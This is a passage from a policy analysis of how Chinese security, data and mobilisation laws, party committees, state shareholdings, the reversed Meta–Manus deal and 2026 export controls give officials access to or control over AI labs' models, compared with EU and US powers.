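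Courts in the member states will enforce a Commission fine against property on their territory, but American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The Commission can try to collect for five years after a fine becomes final, and each attempt restarts the five years. The debt would therefore mainly deter a developer with no property in Europe from opening a business there. When the Dutch data protection regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, it observed that earlier fines from other European countries had not changed the company's conduct, and said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

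Losing the European market is the heavier threat, especially for a developer with many customers there. A company that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe will usually open its servers to inspectors rather than leave. One with a few thousand European users can leave, although the Commission may still regard its model as a systemic risk, because the definition covers foreseeable damage as well as reach. Officials can then try to work through intermediaries such as app stores. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which limited the model's use but gave Italy no access to it.

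US export controls may be a harder problem for American developers. If the June export order against Anthropic had still been in force in August, the company would have needed a US licence before letting European inspectors use Claude Fable 5. The AI Act makes no exception for developers whose own government forbids the access the EU demands.

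## China's intelligence, data and mobilisation laws

China has no law specifically about an AI developer's weights, but its security laws impose broad duties to help the state. The best known of these duties is in Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which American officials often cite as proof that Beijing can obtain anything a Chinese company holds. Other Chinese laws get less attention but apply more clearly to model weights, because they expressly cover data or software.

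Chinese officials often don't need to compel access to model weights, because labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their main models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) found that open releases had continued despite speculation since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force labs to close their models. The laws matter when officials want weights that labs have withheld, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done with some of their strongest models. They also matter when officials want users' conversations or help from a lab's engineers.

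### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies use this duty by asking organisations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require".

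Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law lets officers who have approval and show their credentials enter restricted places, question people, and inspect or take relevant files, materials and articles. A disk holding weights could easily count as an "article". Article 17 allows requisition, but only of things such as vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, which the agency must return when the task is over. It would let officers occupy a server room, but it is poorly suited to taking a copy of the weights. The agency must pay for what it requisitions, and Article 25 provides compensation for anyone who loses property by helping the agency.

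Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, a person who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The criminal law allows up to three years in prison when obstruction of the security services has serious consequences. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work. It is unclear whether a polite refusal counts as obstruction.

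China's National Intelligence Law places formal limits on the intelligence agencies. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. Article 27 lets anyone report abuses to the responsible authorities, but it does not mention a court.

An early draft of China's intelligence law listed companies among those required to assist, but the final version refers only to "organisations". Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for a Swedish research centre on China, thinks the drafters chose the broader word so that no type of organisation would be excluded. She concludes that the law covers a foreign company's operations in China but not the parent company abroad. A Chinese parent company, however, could instruct its foreign subsidiaries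 to help.

Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015, translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), adds a similar duty to assist the police, the state security organs and the relevant military organs. It is as vague as Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, but it also covers assistance to the military in peacetime.

### Powers over data

The Data Security Law of 2021 gives officials a firmer basis for demanding weights. Article 35 applies when police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. They must complete "strict approval formalities", and the organisations concerned "shall cooperate" (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic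 of China*, 2021). A weight file plainly meets that definition, whereas American lawyers would have to argue over whether it was an "article" or a "material".

Article 35 lets officials obtain data that they need for national security or an investigation. A lab could object that officials demanding its model weights want a working tool rather than data for either purpose. But Chinese law defines national security very broadly, and Article 35 leaves the approval rules to other state provisions. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan each.

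The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, is more precise about who decides. Under Article 26, state security officers can inspect or take documents, data and items with the approval of the head of a state security organ at city level or above, but only as far as the task requires. Article 41 requires telecommunications and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" in espionage investigations, according to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), and Article 44 allows requisition on much the same terms as the intelligence law.

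The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give police and state security organs technical support, a duty set out in Article 28 of the 2016 text. A lab with a public chatbot is a network operator, so it could have to help investigators access a suspect's conversations. The most notable amendments of October 2025 concern state support for AI, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), and they create no separate power to take a model.

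China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, give regulators a separate power to inspect providers. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, how it labelled the data, and how its algorithms work. The provider must also supply "necessary" technical and data support. An inspector could argue that this includes the weights, though the wording better fits a demonstration or a test account. Press reports in 2024 described officials from the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, testing a model's answers in a company's conference room. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and the EU's AI Act may similarly exclude research models.

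Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Compliance Week, 2026) calls such controls a release gate. They let the state block a release and give it a good deal of information, but not a copy of the model.

### Mobilisation for war

The legislature revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) calls it the first major revision in sixteen years and says it brings in advanced technology. Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) quotes an official who linked the revision to Xi Jinping's aim of unification with Taiwan.

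China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, reproduced in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), allows mobilisation without a war. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are under threat, and the president then issues the order. If the threat is direct and cannot wait, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, act before the Standing Committee decides, as long as they report to it at the same time.

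Article 49 is the provision that applies most closely to an AI lab. Once mobilisation begins, companies that supply "technology, data, software" to military producers must put those producers' needs first. This resembles a rated order under the American Defense Production Act, but the Chinese law explicitly lists software and data. The article provides compensation for the direct economic losses of companies that carry out military production. This would probably not cover a lab's lost future profits.

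Some duties apply in peacetime. Under Article 26, companies must give truthful answers to official surveys of the country's mobilisation potential, which could cover a lab's chips, staff and models. Article 47 requires companies with defence tasks to keep the necessary technology, data and software in reserve. Articles 27 to 29 provide for a catalogue of important products that must meet defence requirements, which military bodies state at the design stage. If officials put large AI models in that catalogue, the military could ask for changes to a model before a lab had finished building it. American officials would find it hard to obtain such changes under the Defense Production Act.

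The 2010 mobilisation law let local governments requisition "civilian resources" after mobilisation if reserves ran short. It defined these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which suggests physical things. Local officials had to give the owner a receipt, return what they took and compensate the owner for direct losses. The revision adds expropriation to the title of the chapter on requisition. In Chinese law, requisition takes temporary use of property, while expropriation takes ownership. The distinction matters less for model weights than for physical property, because officials can return the weights and keep a copy.

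*Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that the revision of China's defence mobilisation law greatly widens the state's ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly, without transforming the system. It also argues that, in practice, the revision removes state bodies from the decision to mobilise and leaves it to the Communist Party. Article 13 still formally gives that decision to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, though Article 17 puts the commission that coordinates mobilisation under the Party's central leadership. A general mobilisation would be hard to hide and would be an unusual way to obtain one lab's model.

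### What Article 7 means

The dispute over Article 7 is mostly about the words "in accordance with the law". On the broad reading, Article 7 is itself the law that requires cooperation, so an intelligence agency only has to ask. Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) said the act imposed "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, described cooperation as compulsory for "all Chinese everywhere". The American government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned more cautiously that China's laws "may" compel Chinese employees of US companies in China to assist. An American developer whose engineers in Shanghai can access its weights would have to take that warning seriously even on a narrow reading of Article 7.

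On the narrow reading, the phrase refers to other rules, so Article 7 only states a principle, and an agency needs a more specific provision, such as Article 16 or the Data Security Law, before it can demand a file. This is the more natural reading of a general chapter that also contains Article 8. It fits less well with Article 14, which authorises requests for "necessary" help without defining what is necessary or setting any procedure.

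Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the translation site China Law Translate, is among the scholars who think both sides give the text too much weight. He has argued that Article 7 is vague and that Western commentary exaggerates it. The Chinese state's ability to press a company does not depend on this article, so a clause restricting the article would protect the company very little. Carlsson similarly writes that companies find it hard to resist official demands because of underlying power relations and custom rather than any statute. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* likewise presents the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work that the services were already doing.

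In 2018, while the US Federal Communications Commission was considering whether to keep federal subsidies from equipment makers it distrusted, the telecommunications company Huawei submitted a 37-page opinion by a Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, according to the Financial Times. The lawyers argued that no Chinese law let the government order Huawei to put secret access into its equipment. They said the duties to help investigators applied to network operators and internet providers, and Huawei was a manufacturer. They also argued that Article 8 limits Article 7. A London firm, Clifford Chance, reviewed the opinion and generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

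Critics attacked the legal opinions as well as the argument. *Lawfare by proxy*, by the Czech research group Sinopsis, reported that the Clifford Chance review carried a disclaimer that it was not "a legal opinion on the application of PRC law". Huawei's Polish branch had nevertheless presented it as independent legal advice. Sinopsis also pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was deputy secretary of the firm's Party organisation. His Party role is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that the firm misread the statutes.

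Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued in a paper that the opinion was unconvincing, chiefly because the limits on official power it cites mean little if nobody can enforce them against the security services. The blog post *Huawei* reproduces a note in which he acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei's position. In 2019 Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told reporters that organisations and citizens had to assist intelligence work, but that China asks its companies abroad to "strictly abide by local laws".

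An AI lab could not use Huawei's best argument, which is that Huawei is not an operator. A company that runs a chatbot is an operator, so the duties that Zhong Lun said applied to other businesses would also apply to the lab. The narrow reading of Article 7 is probably still correct as a matter of text, but it would help the lab mainly with officials who care about procedure.

### Evidence of handovers

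No Chinese agency is publicly known to have ordered an AI lab to hand over weights or source code. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because the duty of secrecy covers the company and Chinese newspapers would be unlikely to report such an order. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in January 2019 that the company had never received a request to provide improper information, but he would have had to say so even if it had.

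Related cases give a better idea of how officials get information from companies. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration published summaries of thirty algorithms that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies had registered under new rules. The companies had supplied descriptions of how the algorithms worked, and the summaries revealed little. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software library, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. In 2026 the NSA was considering a similar first look at cryptographic findings, but the Chinese ministry punished a company for failing to provide one.

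Chinese companies sometimes refuse to share data with the state. In 2019 Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, and Tencent reportedly declined to share customers' loan data with a credit bureau backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing, and by September 2021 Ant was sending data from its main consumer lending service to the central bank. The regulators had other grievances against Ant, so the data dispute may not have caused its troubles. Ant held out for about two years before giving way to financial regulators, who did not need to use the intelligence law.

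Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, alleged in a 2023 American lawsuit that Communist Party officials inside the company had access to its users' data, including data on protesters in Hong Kong. The access he described was ongoing and did not depend on orders that the company could refuse. ByteDance denied the allegation.

In April 2025, the US House committee on competition with China reported that DeepSeek stored Americans' data in China, that its website contained code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, and that its chatbot suppressed or altered answers on politically sensitive subjects. These findings show that user data was within reach of Chinese law and that DeepSeek followed Chinese content rules, but not that an agency demanded the data or took weights or source code. The committee inferred from provisions such as Article 7 that the government could obtain the data.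 DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so the army could download them without asking the company.

Two months later a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and shared user information with the state. The official offered no public proof. If the claim is true, it is evidence that DeepSeek cooperated, possibly without any legal compulsion.

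### A demand on an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Beihe, in Hangzhou, has 300 employees, a public chatbot and an unreleased model that only its researchers use. Four bodies might want something from it.

The Cyberspace Administration can inspect the chatbot under the generative AI measures. Beihe would have to explain its training data and algorithms, and probably let inspectors test the system. The measures would not cover Beihe's unreleased model until the company applied to release it.

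If the local state security bureau suspected that a foreign spy had stolen the unreleased model, it could, with its chief's approval, demand data under Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law. Beihe could offer its access logs and a digital fingerprint of the file, and point out that the law limits officers to what they need for the task. If the bureau still wanted the weights, Beihe could refuse and risk a fine it could easily afford. Few companies would do so, because the bureau can also investigate the managers, and officials can stop people from leaving the country.

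An intelligence agency might want the model to sort intercepted messages. Officers could rely on Articles 14 and 16 of the intelligence law and would need little more than internal approval and their credentials. Beihe might argue that hosted access was all the help that was "necessary". The agency would answer, as the NSA might, that it cannot send secret messages to a company's servers. The dispute would then be over whether Beihe must supply a copy for the agency's own network. The law provides compensation for losses but no payment for the service, and Beihe's loss from one extra copy would be hard to prove unless the file leaked.

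The army might ask Beihe to remove the model's refusals. In peacetime, the army's best legal argument would be the duty in the National Security Law, which does not mention making a new product. It would more likely offer a contract. After a mobilisation order, it could put Beihe's military work ahead of its work for all other customers.

Beihe could end the dispute by publishing the model's weights, or it could try to move the model abroad. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that days later DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their models for open release and overseas licensing. An account affiliated with state television said the restrictions would cover transferring the technology or putting it on foreign servers, but not overseas use through websites, apps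 and APIs. The US Commerce Department had taken the opposite view in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that officials had also met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. Beijing's public concern in 2026 was thus mostly about models leaving China. Article 36 of the Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. If the European Commission demanded access to Beihe's weights, Beihe might need Beijing's approval first. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes a wider shift towards such rules, in which governments that once blocked foreign information now try to stop their own data from leaving.

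### Appeals and secrecy compared with the United States

Beihe would have some legal remedies. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue over requisitions and the compensation for them, and companies sometimes win against local governments. The law excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and courts also refuse cases about criminal investigations. A lawsuit normally does not suspend the order. The Counter-Espionage Law lets companies appeal to a higher authority within sixty days and then sue, but only over penalties, coercive measures and licences. Beihe might therefore have to refuse an order, be fined and then appeal against the fine. American companies face a similar problem with subpoenas, which they usually have to disobey before they can appeal.

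The bigger difference is that American companies can challenge these demands in court. Yahoo lost its constitutional challenge, but another company won its challenge to a directive in 2022. No company is known to have contested a Chinese intelligence demand before judges who could cancel it, and Chinese courts answer to the Party.

Officials in both the United States and China can demand some data without a judge's approval. The head of an FBI field office can sign a national security letter, much as a city-level security chief in China can approve a demand for data. The American official can obtain only listed customer records, while the Chinese official can ask for any data the task requires. A FISA directive also does not need a judge to approve each target, but it can only make a company help collect that target's communications, a limit that Article 14 does not have.

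The official penalties for refusal can be higher in the United States. The fixed penalties in China's data laws are trivial next to the doubling fines that Yahoo faced. Chinese officials need such penalties less, because the same state controls a lab's licences, much of its financing and often its supply of electricity and chips. The US government used this kind of leverage against Anthropic in February, but Anthropic could still publish its refusal and sue.

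Both systems involve secrecy, but an American company can ask a judge to lift its gag order, and the public gets at least rough totals of the demands. China publishes no comparable figures, and a company that disclosed a request could be punished for doing so. American records can take years to appear, as Yahoo's did. For a Chinese lab, the first public evidence of a demand might come from a leak, a defector or a foreign indictment.

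## Party committees, state shareholders and the Manus order in China

Officials may not need to send a lab a demand if one of them sits on its board or the Communist Party has an organisation among its staff. Both arrangements are common in large Chinese technology companies. Beijing also has a much blunter power over ownership, which it used in April 2026 to undo the sale of Manus, an AI company that had already left China.

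### Party committees

Article 18 of China's current Company Law, in force since July 2024, provides for a Party organisation in each company under the Party's constitution and requires the company to supply the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities. The Party constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three full members work. A small group is formally a branch, and a workplace with a hundred or more members can have a full committee, but people commonly call them all party committees.

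A Party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, Article 170 gives it a leading role and a part in discussing major business decisions. In a private company, its tasks under the Party constitution are to carry out Party policy, supervise the company's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. Neither text lets a private company's committee overrule the board or take files.

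A party secretary at Beihe, the invented Hangzhou lab with an unreleased model, could therefore cite no rule of company law when asking for the weights. But Party members promise to carry out the Party's decisions and can face discipline if they refuse. An engineer who belonged to the Party and could open the weight file might come under pressure without Beihe's managers ever knowing.

It is hard to tell from the Party's figures how common the committees are. The Party reported that at the end of 2017 it had organisations in 1.877 million private companies, or 73.1% of the total. That implies a total of about 2.57 million, but China had more than 27 million private companies at the time, so the share of all private companies was about 7%. The Party presumably left out the many tiny firms. Nearly all of the largest companies have committees, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and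 Huawei.

The evidence that these committees direct business decisions is thin. In April 2018 regulators shut down a popular joke app run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The pressure came from the regulators, and the larger role for the Party was part of the apology. In 2020 Ye Qing, a vice chairman of the official federation for private business, proposed that party organisations in private firms should have a say in hiring and firing, which suggests that not all of them already had one.

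The strongest claim on the other side is still Yintao Yu's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that Party officials inside ByteDance had standing access to user data. ByteDance denies this. Few of the people who run Chinese AI companies are known to be Party members. WireScreen, a firm that traces Chinese corporate ownership, reports in *Built and Owned* (2026) that seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI listed by the news site The Wire China in February 2025 were members, and only one of the seven was a chief executive. Membership is not always public, so the true number may be higher.

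### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, gives a state body more formal power than a party committee has. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, trace it to 2013, when the Party proposed it for state media companies that were taking in outside money. A state fund buys a stake of about 1% and typically receives a board seat and a veto over matters such as investments and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has since bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

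In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing that held the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It reportedly paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000), which would value the whole subsidiary at only 200 million yuan, so the price had little to do with what the business was worth. The state investor named one of the subsidiary's three directors, an official from the internet regulator. According to press accounts of the subsidiary's charter, this director votes on strategy, investment plans and executive pay, and the state investor can choose the person in charge of content. ByteDance says the stake satisfies Chinese licensing rules and has no effect on its business abroad.

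Alibaba's best-known golden share dates from January 2023, when an arm of the regulator's fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary linked to Alibaba's web browser, and gained a board seat. Guangzhou Lujiao does not build models. Alibaba developed its Qwen models in its cloud division, where Cheng and Lim found no state equity. The publicly known golden shares are mostly in companies that distribute news and video, which fits their origin as a tool for controlling media.

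If the state held a golden share in Beihe, the state director would see board papers and could learn early that Beihe was developing a strong model. The director could also vote against publishing it. But a shareholder in a Chinese limited company has a right to copy minutes and financial reports and to ask to see the accounts. That right does not extend to copying the company's technology, and directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets. An official who wanted the weights would still have to get Beihe's consent or use one of the security laws.

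### Who owns the leading labs

The best-known Chinese labs remain largely in their founders' hands. WireScreen followed the share registers of five of them through Chinese corporate filings in August 2026. Where a fund or partnership held the shares, it looked for the owners behind it. StepFun, a Shanghai lab with state investors, was still rebuilding its register. The figures for the other four were:

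| Lab | Founders | State bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28%, with a vote |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1%, through funds |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 72.1% of votes when it listed in January; 22.7% of shares after a share sale in July | No figure given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

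These percentages are stakes in the Chinese operating company, except for the two listed companies, MiniMax and Zhipu. Investors may also hold interests through companies registered abroad, which Chinese filings do not cover.

None of the thirteen shareholders on Moonshot's register is a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies with indirect stakes, including the national pension fund with 7.4%. WireScreen calculates these stakes by multiplying the holdings along each ownership chain. For example, if a city's finance bureau owned a fifth of the investment fund that holds 11.8% of Moonshot, WireScreen would credit the bureau with 0.2 × 11.8% = 2.36%. But the fund's manager normally votes those shares, so the 18.1% total is a better measure of state funding than of state control. Even if all eighteen bodies voted together, they would fall short of the one-third needed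 to block a change to the company's charter, and Yang would keep his majority on ordinary matters.

More state investors backed Chinese AI startups in 2026. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Moonshot had added a Beijing government AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and the state-owned carrier China Mobile as investors. Meituan, a private food delivery company, led the round. China Mobile might ask for terms similar to those it got with its earlier stake in iFlytek, a speech technology company. According to Cheng and Lim, it nominated a director there and gained a place on a committee that advises the board on research priorities, but agreed not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

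DeepSeek dealt with new investors differently. In May, media reported that the state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead the company's first large outside financing, at a valuation above 350 billion yuan. By August, WireScreen's records listed only a national AI fund with 0.28%, worth roughly 1 billion yuan at that valuation. Tencent and the other commercial investors reportedly accepted shares without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The state fund is therefore the only outside investor with a vote, but Liang holds the remaining votes and can always outvote it. The fund can still attend meetings, ask questions and object, and Liang would probably listen because he depends on the state for chips and permits.

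Officials have also reportedly told some AI firms to get their approval before accepting American investment. StepFun dismantled its foreign holding company in April under what WireScreen describes as regulatory pressure on such structures, and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing the same. When the company that shareholders own is based in China, officials can more easily identify its owners and control its shares.

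### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. The company has no frontier model of its own, and its agent runs on Western language models (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The founders built the company in Wuhan and Beijing and launched the product in March 2025. That summer they closed the Chinese offices and moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore, which helped them avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

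Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced that it and other departments would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

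Manus's founders were within China's reach even though the company was not. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China while the review continued, though they could still travel inside the country. China's 2012 exit and entry law lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving, without a criminal charge or a judge's approval, if the departure might harm national security or interests. Because this power applies to Chinese citizens, foreign passports would have protected the founders better than the company's Singapore head office did.

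On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, banned the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The order was one sentence long and did not name Meta or give a reason, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) inferred the legal basis from the office that issued the order, which reviews foreign investment for national security under 2021 measures. Officials could have imposed fines or restrictions under the Commerce Ministry's export and data rules, but those rules do not let them reverse a change of ownership. A competition review could have reversed it, but would have taken longer and required published reasons. The 2021 measures cover investments in "important" technology, let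 the NDRC review unreported deals, and let it order the parties to restore the situation before the deal. Under the Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final, so Meta had no ordinary appeal.

O'Melveny describes this as the first time China had used those measures to undo a completed deal. It also notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any company, which let officials treat the business as Chinese wherever its founders had registered it. The United States also undoes completed deals on security grounds. In 2019 it pushed the Chinese company Kunlun into agreeing to sell the dating app Grindr, but Grindr was an American business, while Manus belonged to a Singapore company that an American one had bought.

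Meta at first replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but it had little practical choice but to comply with the order. Two of the people it had acquired with Manus were in China and could not leave, and Chinese advertisers had provided about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, roughly a tenth of the total. By the start of June, Meta had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). It also told its own employees to phase out Manus, and Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

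In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, to satisfy regulators in some jurisdictions (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). Tencent had been in talks to become its largest shareholder. By early September, the original founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

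The order could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned, even if user data was deleted. Manus had already shared code with Meta, which had integrated the business and had about five months before the June separation to study how the agent worked. If Manus had owned a frontier model, Meta could have copied its weights on the first day, and reversing the sale would not have made them secret again. A state that wants to keep a model at home has to act before the sale closes, which may be why officials spent the following months on export rules and on the people who could leave. By July, China had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at other private firms, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

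Beijing exercised a blocking power in the Manus order, but gained neither a copy of the company's code nor a right to use the product. The power was unusually strong because it reached people and a transaction outside China's territory. The order also left Manus in need of a new main investor, and Tencent was in talks to become one.

### Limits on exporting models

In June and early July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed limits on both closed and open models and on who may fund AI start-ups. They were also investigating Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export law. A summary of a May meeting of legal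 experts, published in an official journal of China's highest court, had proposed a graded system. Developers of basic open tools would file a simple notice, stronger models would face a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive ones from public release or keep them inside the country.

At the July talks, officials asked about limiting downloads of weights by foreign users while still letting them use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. That would have ended the main way Chinese labs win users abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that industry participants warned the regulators against tighter controls.

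The draft that the ministry published on 16 October did not restrict hosted access and was milder than the July talks had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that the controls would exclude technology already in the public domain. The outright bans are narrower, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that they include the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

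Exporters had to register certain technology transfers immediately, from 16 October, although the consultation on the list itself ran until 15 November. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called the two labs' clearance state approval, while 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) described a registration. The difference matters because a ministry that grants approval can withhold it to stop a release, whereas receiving a registration gives it no such power. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that an account linked to state television told companies they could carry on with their business "as usual".

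MiniMax's registration covers recent models and some forthcoming ones, for open release and for licensing abroad. The ministry can therefore learn about a model before the public does, which is useful to officials even if they never refuse one. The US government obtained similar early notice in 2026 through its testing framework. The new rules did not stop open releases, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights could be downloaded while the draft was still open for comment (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)).

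### State-directed or private under constraint

People who regard the labs as state-directed can point first to Manus, where the state treated a private company's technology and founders as national assets after the company had left China, and got its way within months. They can add that influence often works through personal ties that share registers do not record. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's hundred largest private companies that found only five founders or controllers with no formal tie to the party-state. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilisation to make China self-reliant in AI, and state investors now provide computing power and data as well as money. A lab that depends on these investors may do what officials want without being ordered to.

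Control and funding are the first evidence that China's AI developers are private firms under heavy constraint. Founders control DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the state did not create any of the five labs that WireScreen studied. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that the state spends most heavily on chips and gives model developers much less direct help. The main direct support it found for models was local vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Cheng and Lim found that state bodies owned an average of 6.17 percent of fifteen companies that the government had named as AI champions, and that officials steered them largely through subsidies.

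Cheng and Lim's average understates the state's presence because it counts only shares in parent companies. It lists Alibaba and Tencent at zero, although a state fund holds golden shares in their subsidiaries. On the other hand, nearly half of the total comes from Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state holds 41.6%. Neither correction settles the dispute, because a 1% stake can carry a veto, while an 18% stake held through funds may carry hardly any influence.

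Cases in which a lab and the state wanted different things are better evidence, but they are rare. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's chips to run the model. So the state persuaded a private lab to try Huawei's chips but did not stop it from going back to Nvidia's. The October export draft also suggests bargaining, since it dropped the broad limits on downloads that officials had discussed with companies in July. But officials may have decided that the spread of Chinese models abroad served the country, in which case the companies got the outcome they wanted because they already agreed with the state.

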